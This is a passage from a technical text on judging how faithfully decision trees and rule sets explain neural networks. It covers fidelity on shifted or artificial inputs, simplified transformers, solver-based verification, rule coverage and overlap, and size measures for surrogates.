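These choices matter when building a surrogate as well as when scoring it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) presents an algorithm that draws new inputs as it grows a tree. Its trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, at every size compared, and the extra inputs reduced overfitting most in large trees. *ReasonX* (2026) notes that some surrogate trees learn from artificial inputs meant to be plausible, such as ones close to the case that needs explaining.

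### The objection that some inputs never occur

Many artificial inputs could never arise in practice, such as a pregnant man or a patient whose two records of the same measurement differ wildly. The network was never trained to give sensible outputs for them. A tree with a limited number of leaves has fewer for real inputs if it uses some on impossible ones. On this view, A's 76% is irrelevant because it comes from inputs that nobody will submit.

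The first of two good replies is that "never" describes only the data collected so far. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani point out in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) that people often study a model to find out whether it will work elsewhere. They cite a pattern that experts found in medical data, in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared unlikely to die. The experts judged the pattern would not hold if the underlying data changed. A surrogate scored only on the original data can miss the network's reliance on such a pattern.

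Readers also use trees to answer what-if questions. At x1 = x2 = 0.65, the network outputs yes, and lowering x2 to 0.3 changes this to no. Surrogate A gets this change wrong despite its 100% fidelity on the data. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that a stricter score limits such errors for numerical outputs. The score takes the surrogate's largest error over all permitted small changes to each input, then averages these errors over the inputs. If the score is at most ε, changing one feature by a permitted amount moves the surrogate's and the network's outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

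A compromise is to require agreement only on plausible inputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe ways to do this, such as comparing only in regions that contain data or have a high enough density of it. The definition of plausible is still a choice, and it can affect the ranking. If x2 may differ from x1 by a random amount of up to 0.1, A scores 97.5% and B 92.5%. If the limit is 0.2, both score 95%.

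The objection that such inputs "never occur" is right when the goal is to predict the network's output on cases like those already seen, and held-out data are then the proper test. The objection is much weaker for what-if questions, and it fails for a network about to be used somewhere new, because some of the inputs of interest are then ones that supposedly never occur.

### Rule sets tested in a new place

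Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. For each dataset, they used records from one place to build rule sets explaining a five-layer network, then measured the rule sets' fidelity on records from the other.

One study introduced an algorithm, ROPE, and compared it with an existing one, MUSE. MUSE optimises fidelity on the data it receives. ROPE also samples small changes to each input and counts a rule as wrong on that input if any change makes the network output another class. This penalises rules that hold only while certain features vary together.

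ROPE's penalty is stricter than the worst result under any single shift of the whole data set. For surrogate A, shifting x2 up or down by 0.2 for every input causes at most 10% disagreement. But the upward and downward shifts affect different inputs, so 20% of the inputs have some shift that causes a disagreement. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the stricter quantity because it is easier to compute.

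| Data | MUSE | ROPE, one rule set | ROPE, several rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% → 59% | 64% → 61% | 82% → 77% |
| School | 66% → 51% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 71% |
| Health | 79% → 61% | 73% → 69% | 84% → 78% |

In each cell, the first figure is fidelity in the place where the rules were built and the second is fidelity in the new place. MUSE's fidelity fell by 15 to 18 points. On all three data sets, a single ROPE rule set had lower fidelity than MUSE's rules in the original place but higher fidelity in the new one, the same reversal as between A and B. With two classes, always predicting the network's more common output agrees with the network on at least half the inputs, so MUSE's 51% in the second school district may be no better than a constant prediction.

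The drops probably overstate the effect of moving. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the first figure on the same records used to build the rules, so overfitting could account for part of the fall. A test on new records from the first place would have separated the two causes. Size may also matter, because they allowed MUSE a larger explanation than the single ROPE rule set, and small rule sets tend to overfit less. They matched the version of ROPE with several rule sets to MUSE in size, and it had higher fidelity in both places.

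They also ran a test in which they knew the right answer, because the model to be explained was a rule set. They trained it on bail records from one state and built explanations from the other state's records. MUSE recovered an average of 4.4 of the model's rules, and ROPE recovered about 6.2. This is better evidence than fidelity alone that training on perturbed inputs helps an algorithm find what a model computes.

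Further experiments on artificial data changed the features' correlations, means or variances separately. MUSE again lost the most fidelity, and even small changes in the means affected it, while ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity when the correlations changed. However, the networks were trained on random labels, so they had learned noise. Their outputs may vary more erratically between training examples than those of a network that has learned a real pattern.

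*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a more recent study of attackers who copy a model by querying it, found that the choice of inputs made little difference. It reports the same trends under two fidelity measures and keeps the one that better reflects the whole input space. The copied models were decision trees and forests of trees, so an exact copy was possible, and an exact copy scores 100% on any distribution. When a small tree only approximates a neural network, its fidelity can vary with the distribution of inputs.

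### Simplified transformers

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how simplified models behave on new kinds of input. It simplifies one part of a transformer, rather than extracting trees or rules, and compares the result with the original. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one symbol at a time. A mechanism called attention determines which earlier symbols matter at each position. Each position has a list of numbers called a query, each earlier position has a list called a key, and attention goes mainly to the positions whose keys best match the query.

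Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences from Dyck-(20,10), a language of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The transformers had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. This requires tracking the nesting depth and finding the most recent bracket still open at that depth.

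They simplified the queries and keys in the second layer in two ways, each based on 1,000 training sequences. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the numbers vary most, and they kept only the first few. Clustering sorts the queries and keys into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group. In both cases, the rest of the network stayed as it was. They then counted how often the original and the simplified network predicted the same bracket on test sets of 20,000 sequences:

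- In the "seen structure" set, the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, but with different bracket types. With the 32 dimensions of the queries and keys reduced to just four, the predictions were the same nearly 100% of the time.
- In the "unseen structure" sets, the pattern was new. The original network was almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.
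- In the "unseen depth" set, the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. The original was about 75% accurate, and the simplified networks again matched it less well. A version with eight dimensions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

There is always an even number of brackets between two matching ones, and whether the depth is odd or even stands out strongly in the queries and keys. The errors suggest that the simplified networks kept this coarse feature, which was enough for easy sequences, but lost some of the information about exact depth. As a result, they tended to attend to a bracket at the wrong depth.

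A third simplification gave all attention to the single best-matching key. It needs no training data and was faithful on every test set except the one with unseen nesting depths. On that set, the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original, so someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting, whereas the SVD version would have led them to underestimate it.

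The near-100% agreement was measured on sequences with seen structures. According to an appendix to the paper, these had at most 30 brackets and were much shorter than typical training sequences. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sequences in the same way as the training set, almost all of them had new structures, because so many structures are possible (thirty brackets can form about 9.7 million balanced patterns). The results on these sequences were nearly identical to those on long sequences with unseen structures. The near-100% figure therefore reflects unusually easy inputs, and ordinary held-out data would already have revealed much of the problem. Only the test with deeper nesting clearly goes beyond the training distribution.

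They also trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, a statistically significant difference. The gap was largest for predictions that need precise copying or matching. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on another language. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code. In a separate task, translating instructions into commands, there was a small gap for longer sequences and none for a familiar verb used in new combinations.

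These simplified models are still transformers with nearly all their original parts, whereas a decision tree replaces the whole network and might do worse, so the size of the gaps cannot be carried over to trees. Later work suggests that the problem extends to other kinds of explanation. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies explanations that rebuild a network's internal activity from a learned set of directions. It finds that new kinds of input make the network use directions the explanation was not trained to reconstruct.

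### Checking every input at a leaf

Average fidelity can hide rare disagreements, whatever distribution the inputs come from. A worst-case check is a search for any input on which the surrogate and the network disagree. For a tree, we can search one leaf at a time, since each leaf has a single output and covers a region defined by the tests on its path.

Surrogate B has three leaves. The network outputs yes when its sum is above 0.2. On the leaf "x1 above 0.7", the first hidden unit contributes more than 0.2 and the second contributes at least zero, so the network always outputs yes. The same argument applies to the leaf where x1 is at most 0.7 and x2 is above 0.7. On the "no" leaf, both inputs can be as high as 0.7, which gives a sum of 0.4. The point (0.7, 0.7) is therefore a counterexample, because the network outputs yes there and the surrogate outputs no.

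The result is stricter than a leaf's average fidelity, which *ReasonX* defines as the estimated probability that the model gives the leaf's output. B's "no" leaf has a fidelity of 86% on the data and 96% on the square. Trepan's test for whether to stop splitting a node is also statistical, because a run of identical outputs makes disagreement unlikely but does not rule it out.

We can use a counterexample to improve the tree. If we split B's "no" leaf at x1 = 0.5 and then at x2 = 0.5, we can prove the output on every new leaf except the square where both inputs are between 0.5 and 0.7. This square is 4% of the input space but contains 20% of the data. Splitting it at 0.6 in both directions leaves two unproven squares, which together have half the area and contain no data. Every further round halves the unproven area and doubles the number of unproven leaves, because the network's boundary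 is slanted.

### Thrun's validity interval analysis

Thrun developed a way to prove rules like this in 1995. His method, validity interval analysis, gives every unit in the network an interval that its value must lie in. To prove a rule, it assumes the opposite output and looks for a contradiction. Take the rule "yes if x1 exceeds 0.7":

1. Assume that the network outputs no, so that its sum is at most 0.2.
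2. Work forwards from the inputs. The first hidden unit must be above 0.2, and the second must be between 0 and 0.5.
3. Work backwards from the output. Since the second unit is at least 0, the first can be at most 0.2.
4. The first unit cannot be both above 0.2 and at most 0.2, so the assumption is false and the rule holds for every input.

In larger networks, the method repeats the forward and backward steps through all the layers. It tightens the intervals with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to linear limits. The rules can come from any source. Thrun suggests taking them from a decision tree trained on the same data as the network, which amounts to checking a surrogate leaf by leaf.

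A contradiction proves that the assumed values are impossible, but the method can miss impossible values because it analyses each layer separately and can overlook that certain units are never high together. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and adds up four hidden units, two equal to max(0, 1 − 2x) and two equal to max(0, 2x − 1). The first pair is positive only below x = 0.5 and the second only above it, so the total never exceeds 2. But the intervals allow all four units to equal 1 at once. If we assume a total above 2.5, any three units could supply it without the fourth, so no interval shrinks and the method finds no contradiction.

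Thrun applied the method to a network that modelled a robot arm, to find which joint positions would make the arm hit its table. He started from random positions and widened each rule as long as he could prove it. One thousand rules covered 61.6% of the input space and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The rules became more specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, like the shrinking squares in the example.

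### Solvers and the cost of certainty

Modern solvers can avoid this weakness by analyzing the whole network at once. Once we fix which ReLU units are on, the output is a linear function of the inputs, as in surrogate C, and linear programming can find the largest output on a leaf. On B's "no" leaf, the sum is 0 with both units off, at most 0.2 with either one on alone, and at most 0.4 with both on. These four cases are enough here, but a network with n hidden units can require 2ⁿ.

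*When to Trust AI* (2023) surveys methods that avoid examining every case separately. Some translate the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver, and others use branch and bound, which rules out groups of cases with quick estimates. All can still take exponential time in the worst case. Small leaves help because narrow limits on the inputs often determine whether a unit is on or off. For example, on a leaf where x1 is at most 0.5, the first hidden unit is always off.

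Complexity theory gives reason to expect the difficulty to persist. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study the problem of deciding whether some input within given linear limits leads to an output within given limits. Searching a leaf for an input on which the surrogate and the network disagree is a problem of this form. They repair gaps in earlier proofs that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Simplifying the surrogate does not remove the difficulty, because even checking a surrogate that always answers "no" requires finding out whether the network ever outputs "yes".

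The number of inputs also matters. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible method in how its running time grows with the number of inputs. But *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is hard even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. The hard cases must have many layers, since Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the total number of ReLU units is bounded. All these results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check.

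Results for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, do not carry over to networks. Vidal and Ferry explain that checking whether two single trees compute the same function takes polynomial time. It only requires comparing each leaf of one with each leaf of the other, so two trees with eight leaves each need at most 64 comparisons. Deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard. An existing algorithm can still convert an ensemble into the smallest single tree that computes the same function, and users can limit it to regions that contain data.

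A solver can prove fidelity only for the model and inputs it is given. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to compare short programs with parts of a transformer over a stated set of inputs. The solver either finds an input on which they differ or proves that none exists. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so separate tests must check that the deployed network behaves like the exact one.

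The choice of inputs can also decide whether a surrogate passes. Over the whole square, A fails on both leaves, with counterexamples at (0.65, 0.3) for the "yes" leaf and (0.3, 0.9) for the "no" leaf. If we add the constraint x1 = x2, the solver proves that A agrees with the network on every remaining input. B fails with or without the constraint, because its counterexample (0.7, 0.7) satisfies x1 = x2.

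## Coverage: how much of the input space the rules speak for

Two of surrogate B's three leaves always match the network, but its "no" leaf fails near the point (0.7, 0.7). A tree has to give some output there. A rule set can keep only the rules that always hold and leave the other inputs without a rule. For the two-input network, three such rules are:

- the x1 rule: yes if x1 exceeds 0.7
- the x2 rule: yes if x2 exceeds 0.7
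- the "no" rule: no if both inputs are at most 0.5

All three rules have a precision of 100%, because the network's output always matches theirs on the inputs they cover. Their coverage (the share of inputs that meet their conditions) and their overlap (the share that meet the conditions of two or more rules) depend on where the inputs come from.

| | Whole square | Data (diagonal) |
|---|---|---|
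| Coverage of the x1 rule | 30% | 30% |
| Coverage of the x2 rule | 30% | 30% |
| Coverage of the "no" rule | 25% | 50% |
| Overlap | 9% | 30% |
| Coverage of the set | 76% | 80% |

The rule set's coverage is the sum of the three rules' individual coverages minus the overlap in the top right corner, where the x1 and x2 rules both apply. On the data, these two rules apply to exactly the same inputs.

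This overlap is harmless, since both rules output yes. Rules contradict each other when they apply to the same input but give different outputs. Suppose we shorten the "no" rule to "no if x1 is at most 0.5". Coverage of the square rises to 86%, but the shortened rule contradicts the x2 rule wherever x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 exceeds 0.7, which is 15% of the square. The network outputs yes there, so the shortened rule's precision is 70%. On the diagonal, its precision is still 100% and no contradiction occurs.

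When two rules contradict each other on an input, at least one of them mispredicts the network's output. The share of inputs with a contradiction therefore cannot exceed the rules' combined error, the sum of coverage × (1 − precision) over the rules. In the example, this limit is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which equals the share of inputs with a contradiction.

A tree has full coverage and no overlap, because each input ends at exactly one leaf. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) points out that the paths must therefore cover the entire data set, even where this is unrealistic. B's "no" leaf covers 49% of the square. The rule set splits that region into 25% of the square where "no" is always right and 24% that its rules don't cover, but the tree doesn't show this distinction.

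### Three ways to report one rule set

Most rule sets have a default rule for uncovered inputs. If the default is "no", our three rules give the same output as surrogate B on every input, so their fidelity is 98% on the square and 90% on the data. In general,

fidelity = c × p + (1 − c) × q,

where c is the coverage of the set, p is the agreement with the network on covered inputs, and q is the default rule's agreement on the rest. Here q is 92% on the square but only 50% on the data, where the default is no better than a coin toss.

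Researchers can report the same three rules in different ways:

| What the figure counts | Whole square | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Covered inputs only | 100% | 100% |
| All inputs, with uncovered ones as errors | 76% | 80% |
| All inputs, with "no" as the default | 98% | 90% |
| All inputs, with "yes" as the default | 78% | 90% |

If a paper reports only one of these figures, readers cannot compare its rules with a tree. Reporting c, p and q separately avoids this problem.

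With "no" as the default, deleting the "no" rule would not change any output. But coverage of the data would drop from 80% to 30%, because the rule set would no longer distinguish inputs where "no" is certain from inputs where it is a guess.

### Coverage of the data and coverage of the space

Thrun's robot-arm rules covered 84.4% of the input space. Most later papers instead report the share of records covered, which can differ greatly from the share of the input space when there are many features.

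Suppose a table has ten columns whose values are identical within each record and spread evenly from 0 to 1 across records. The rule "no if all ten are at most 0.5" covers half the records but only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the space. With twenty such columns, the equivalent rule would still cover half the records but only about a millionth of the space. Rules can also cover a larger share of the space than of the records. Ten rules, one for each column, of the form "yes if this column exceeds 0.7" together cover 30% of the records and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of the space.

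Rules can therefore cover a high share of the records without describing the network on unfamiliar inputs, or a high share of the input space without describing it on real cases.

### The trade between precision and coverage

A rule usually covers more inputs if we allow it some errors. We can see this by lowering the cutoff in the x1 rule:

| Rule | Coverage (square and data) | Precision on the square | Precision on the data |
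|---|---|---|---|
| yes if x1 exceeds 0.70 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| yes if x1 exceeds 0.67 | 33% | 95% | 100% |
| yes if x1 exceeds 0.60 | 40% | 86% | 100% |
| yes if x1 exceeds 0.50 | 50% | 76% | 80% |

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, handle the trade by fixing the precision and maximising the coverage. Their method explains one output at a time. For an input x and a model f, it looks for a rule A that x satisfies and that solves

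maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here prec(A) is the probability that an input satisfying A gets the same output from f as x does. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 95% and δ to 5%, so they want to be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 95%. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search, keeps this formulation.

The search starts with an empty rule, which covers every input, and adds one condition at a time. It queries the model on sampled inputs until it has identified the ten most precise candidates, then extends those. Among the rules that reach the precision threshold, it returns the one with the largest coverage. Adding a condition never increases coverage, so the search can discard any candidate that covers less than the best rule found so far. A rule that specifies every feature of x always reaches the threshold, but it covers almost no inputs.

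For tabular data, the method generates samples by holding the rule's conditions fixed and filling in the remaining features from a real row. This removes any dependence between the fixed features and the others. In our example, it would pair a high x1 with any x2 and so measure precision on the square. It would stop at a cutoff of about 0.67, although a cutoff of 0.60 already gives perfect precision on the data.

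Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on three tables, covering incomes, re-arrests of released prisoners, and loans. Average precision on new records was between 93.4% and 99.7%. Average coverage was much lower, and it was lowest for the neural network on every table:

| Average coverage of one rule | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
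| Re-arrest | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Loans | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |

A typical rule for the re-arrest network thus applied to about one former prisoner in ninety. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) similarly found fairly high coverage on simple models and lower coverage on a more complex one. Its own rules covered more inputs on the complex model, but it set no minimum precision, and the rules were right only 80–90% of the time on most data sets.

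Inputs near a boundary between classes need very specific rules, which is one cause of low coverage. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a man's predicted chance of a high income was 57%, and the rule for that prediction needed nine conditions.

To describe a whole model, a few rules are chosen that together cover as many records as possible. For the boosted trees on the re-arrest data, ten chosen rules covered about 50% of records. Ten rules of average coverage would cover at most 48%, and only if none overlapped, so the chosen rules must have been broader than average.

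Some versions of the method do not measure coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of *Anchors*, looks for the shortest precise rule, and *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the default software for text does the same because coverage takes a lot of computation. Length is an imperfect substitute because a rule that requires one rare word is as short as one that requires a common word, but covers far fewer sentences.

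Clear coverage can help people recognise when they do not know the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs, or to answer "I don't know" if they were not very confident. After seeing one rule for the income model, students made predictions in 43% of cases and were always right. After seeing one explanation from LIME, a method that gives each feature a weight, they made predictions in 89% of cases, but only 68% of those predictions were right. Rules did not have this advantage on the re-arrest data, where about 98% of both groups' predictions were right and the LIME group answered more than twice as many questions. After a second explanation of the income model, the LIME group made predictions in 79% of cases and was right in 90% of those, while the group shown rules made predictions in 62% of cases and was right in 87% of those.

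### Coverage and overlap as objectives

*Anchors* builds each rule separately, so two rules can apply to the same input. Other algorithms choose all the rules together and include coverage and overlap in the score they optimise. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) did this for classifiers learned directly from data. Its criteria favour small sets of short rules that rarely overlap, leave few records uncovered and include every class.

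They average overlap over pairs of rules, which gives a different figure from the one above. Our three rules form three pairs, and only one pair overlaps, so the average on the square is 3% instead of 9%. Cutting the "no" rule in half makes six pairs and lowers the average to 1.5%, although no output changes.

MUSE, which Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) introduced, applies the same idea to surrogates. Its rules have two levels: an outer condition that picks out a group, such as people over 50, and inner rules for that group. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), which adapts MUSE to study misplaced trust, gives MUSE's full objective. The objective is a weighted sum that rewards cover, the number of training records that satisfy at least one rule. It penalises disagreement with the model, the number of conditions, repeated use of a feature at both levels, and rule overlap,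 which is the number of extra rules that apply to each record. Separate limits apply to the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. If rules still contradict each other on a record, MUSE uses the most accurate one.

The score needs the cover term because an empty rule set has no overlap, no conditions and no wrong rules. Cover and overlap both depend on the training records. Suppose we score our three rules on 100 records spread evenly along the diagonal, ignoring the two-level structure. The rules cover 80 records, and 30 of these satisfy two rules. Deleting the x2 rule removes all the overlap and one condition while leaving cover at 80 and disagreement at zero, so the score improves whatever the weights. With "no" as the default, fidelity stays at 90% on these records but falls from 98% to 77% on the square. Penalizing overlap can therefore remove a rule that looks redundant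 only because two features vary together in the training records. This may be one reason MUSE's rules lost so much fidelity in a new place.

### NN2Rules' full and shortened lists

*NN2Rules* tests what happens when a complete rule list loses some coverage. The full list has a rule for every input on which the network outputs "yes", so an input that matches no rule is always a "no". The shortened list keeps only rules with support, meaning that at least one training record satisfies them. An input that matches none of these rules still gets "no", even though the network may output "yes" for it.

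The experiments used networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units, on four data sets about incomes, contraceptive use, nursery admissions and car acceptability. All features were categorical, with numerical ones sorted into three bins, so the number of possible inputs was finite.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules with support | Fidelity of shortened list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
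|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Every rule in the shortened list is still exact, so the list's only possible error is outputting "no" where the network outputs "yes".

Removing 96% of the rules for the income data lowered fidelity by less than one point, while removing 10% of the rules for the cars data lowered it by 5.5 points. The number of rules removed therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much coverage is lost. In the income data, the training records with a positive label contain only 1,793 distinct combinations of features, fewer than 2% of those possible. Most of the 12,802 rules describe what the network does on combinations that rarely occur.

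The last column is more worrying for anyone looking for the network's mistakes, because the shortened list reproduced only about half of them on the nursery and cars data. In each case it missed, the network had wrongly output "yes" on an input without a supported rule, and the list correctly defaulted to "no". The percentages are consistent with 17 of 32 errors for nursery and 7 of 13 for cars, and such small counts make them imprecise. Even so, a simplified version of Trepan that made no extra queries reproduced far more of the nursery errors, 87.5%.

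### Five extraction methods on fifteen data sets

In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, Vilone and Longo (2021) compared five extraction methods on networks trained on 15 public data sets. They call coverage "completeness" and measure overlap with the pairwise average.

Trepan and C4.5Rule-PANE, which applies the C4.5 rule learner to the network's outputs, had full coverage and no overlap on every data set. REFNE, which searches for combinations of up to three conditions that pick out one class, had full coverage on only four. Three conditions were often too few, and on a chess data set REFNE produced no rules because none passed the minimum fidelity of 50%. The other two methods, RxREN and RxNCM, which consider each feature separately, covered most inputs, but their rules often overlapped heavily.

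Fidelity never exceeds coverage in the results, which indicates that Vilone and Longo counted uncovered inputs as errors. Dividing fidelity by coverage therefore gives the agreement on covered inputs alone:

| Data set and method | Rules | Coverage | Fidelity | Agreement on covered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, REFNE | 9 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Shuttle, REFNE | 22,028 | 19.1% | 18.7% | 98% |
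| Person activity, REFNE | 33,507 | 35.0% | 3.1% | 9% |
| Connect 4, REFNE | 3 | 100% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Letter recognition, RxREN | 1 | 100% | 4.3% | 4% |

The nine bank rules look perfect or almost useless depending on which figure a paper reports. RxREN's single rule, at the bottom of the table, covers every image but assigns them all the same letter, so its full coverage is worthless. Vilone and Longo also report the fraction of classes that a rule set can output, which reveals this failure because the rule can output only one of the 26 letters.

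Rules with high overlap may agree or contradict each other. On the bank data, RxNCM produced two rules that both applied to every customer and had the same output. On a data set of online shoppers, it again produced two rules, and 94% of sessions satisfied both, but one rule predicted a purchase and the other predicted no purchase.

Vilone and Longo ranked the methods on eight measures and found that none was consistently better than the rest. Rule sets that do very little can score well on many of these measures. RxREN's single rule for the letter data disagrees with the network on 96% of inputs, but it does well on five of the eight because it has full coverage, no overlap, the fewest possible rules, the shortest possible length, and an output that hardly ever changes when the input does.

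## Counting rules, leaves and depth

RxREN's single rule for the letter data scored well partly because it was so short. Researchers reward shortness because they usually take size as a stand-in for comprehensibility. A size measure is a count read off the surrogate's text. The common ones are:

- **Rules:** the number of if-then rules in a list or set.
- **Conditions per rule:** the average number of conditions in a rule.
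- **Leaves:** the number of endpoints of a tree, each of which gives one rule.
- **Internal nodes:** the number of tests in a tree. If every test has two outcomes, this is one less than the number of leaves.
- **Maximum depth:** the number of tests on the longest path.
- **Average path length:** the number of tests that an input passes through on average. It is the sum over the leaves of (share of inputs reaching the leaf) × (depth of the leaf).
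- **Symbols:** the number of feature conditions written in a tree's tests. A test that combines three features counts as three.

The three surrogates for the two-input network score as follows, with conditions per rule averaged over the leaves and path length averaged over the data on the diagonal:

| Surrogate | Leaves | Internal nodes | Maximum depth | Conditions per rule | Average path | Symbols |
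|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 7 |

In B, 30% of the data reach a leaf after one test and 70% after two, so the average path length is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. In C, half the data reach a leaf after two tests and half after three. C has six tests but seven symbols because one test, x1 + x2 > 1.2, combines both inputs.

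Average path length is the only one of these measures that depends on the evaluation distribution. On the whole square, C's average rises to 2.75, because fewer inputs reach its shallowest leaf. Four of C's seven leaves contain no data, so they add to the leaf count but do not affect the average path length on the data.

Counts also depend on how we write the surrogate. B has five conditions when written as three separate rules, but only two when written as a rule list: "yes if x1 exceeds 0.7; otherwise yes if x2 exceeds 0.7; otherwise no". *NN2Rules* counts only the rules that output yes, so its lists look shorter than a tree whose "no" leaves are also counted.

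### Trepan's trees by two measures

Craven and Shavlik measured tree size by counting internal nodes and symbols. They compared Trepan with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which both learn directly from the data. ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests. Each C4.5 test uses one feature, so a C4.5 tree's node and symbol counts are the same.

| Domain | Trepan: nodes | Trepan: symbols | C4.5: nodes and symbols | ID2-of-3: nodes | ID2-of-3: symbols |
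|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 47.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 |
| Voting records | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 77.3 |

Trepan's trees have the fewest nodes in every domain, but C4.5's have the fewest symbols in every domain except protein coding. On the heart data, Trepan's tree has a third fewer nodes than C4.5's but 19% more symbols. On the protein-coding data, Trepan's tree is the smallest by both measures, with 10 nodes to C4.5's 155 and 36 symbols to C4.5's 155.

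Craven and Shavlik conclude that Trepan's trees are as comprehensible as those of the conventional algorithms. The symbol counts support this for heart disease and voting, where the difference from C4.5 is small, but on the promoters Trepan's trees have more than twice as many symbols as C4.5's. The node counts also partly reflect a setting, since Trepan was limited to 15 internal nodes, while C4.5 had no limit and cross-validation determined how far to prune its trees.

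### Tests that pack many conditions into one node

Node and symbol counts differ because an m-of-n test counts as one node however many conditions it lists. The test "at least 2 of {a, not b, c}" has three symbols. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs five internal nodes and six leaves to express the same condition.

The saving grows quickly with n. Writing "at least 5 of these 10" as "and" rules takes 252 rules of five conditions each. The smallest equivalent tree with single-feature tests has 462 leaves, 252 for the different ways to reach five true conditions and 210 for the different ways to reach six false ones.

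A test on a weighted sum packs in even more, because each feature can have its own weight. We can write Craven's five-input network in several ways:

| Form | Rules or leaves | Internal nodes | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" rules, with "no" as the default | 3 rules | – | 9 |
| Tree with single-feature tests | 7 leaves | 6 | 6 |
| Tree with an m-of-n test | 3 leaves | 2 | 4 |
| Tree with a weighted sum | 2 leaves | 1 | 4 |

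All four compute the same function. The last one scores best on node count because it has only one test, 6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 > 9. But that test is the network's own formula, which the rules were supposed to make readable. Symbol counts penalise weighted sums more heavily than node counts do, but they ignore the weights themselves, which a reader also has to take in.

### How exact rewritings grow

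Trees that rewrite a ReLU network exactly rely on such weighted sums. Each combination of on and off units is an activation pattern, and the network's output is linear within each pattern, as in surrogate C. The standard conversion therefore tests units one at a time until it identifies the pattern, then applies that pattern's linear function. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind, and notes that finding and storing all the linear regions is difficult.

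With T units there are at most 2ᵀ patterns. Surrogate C comes from two units, so it has four regions. Three of them need one more comparison to settle the class, so C has seven leaves. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) quotes this upper limit and a lower limit on how many regions a network of a given shape can have. For two inputs, each extra layer of ten units multiplies the upper limit by 1,024 and the lower limit by 25, so the number of regions possible grows exponentially with depth.

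Networks with few inputs cannot produce most of these patterns. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches between on and off at a line, and ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. With four inputs the maximum for ten units is 386, and with ten inputs it is the full 1,024. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, therefore split on a unit only if both outcomes are possible for the inputs that reach the node. They prove that the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, whereas in earlier conversions it could grow exponentially.

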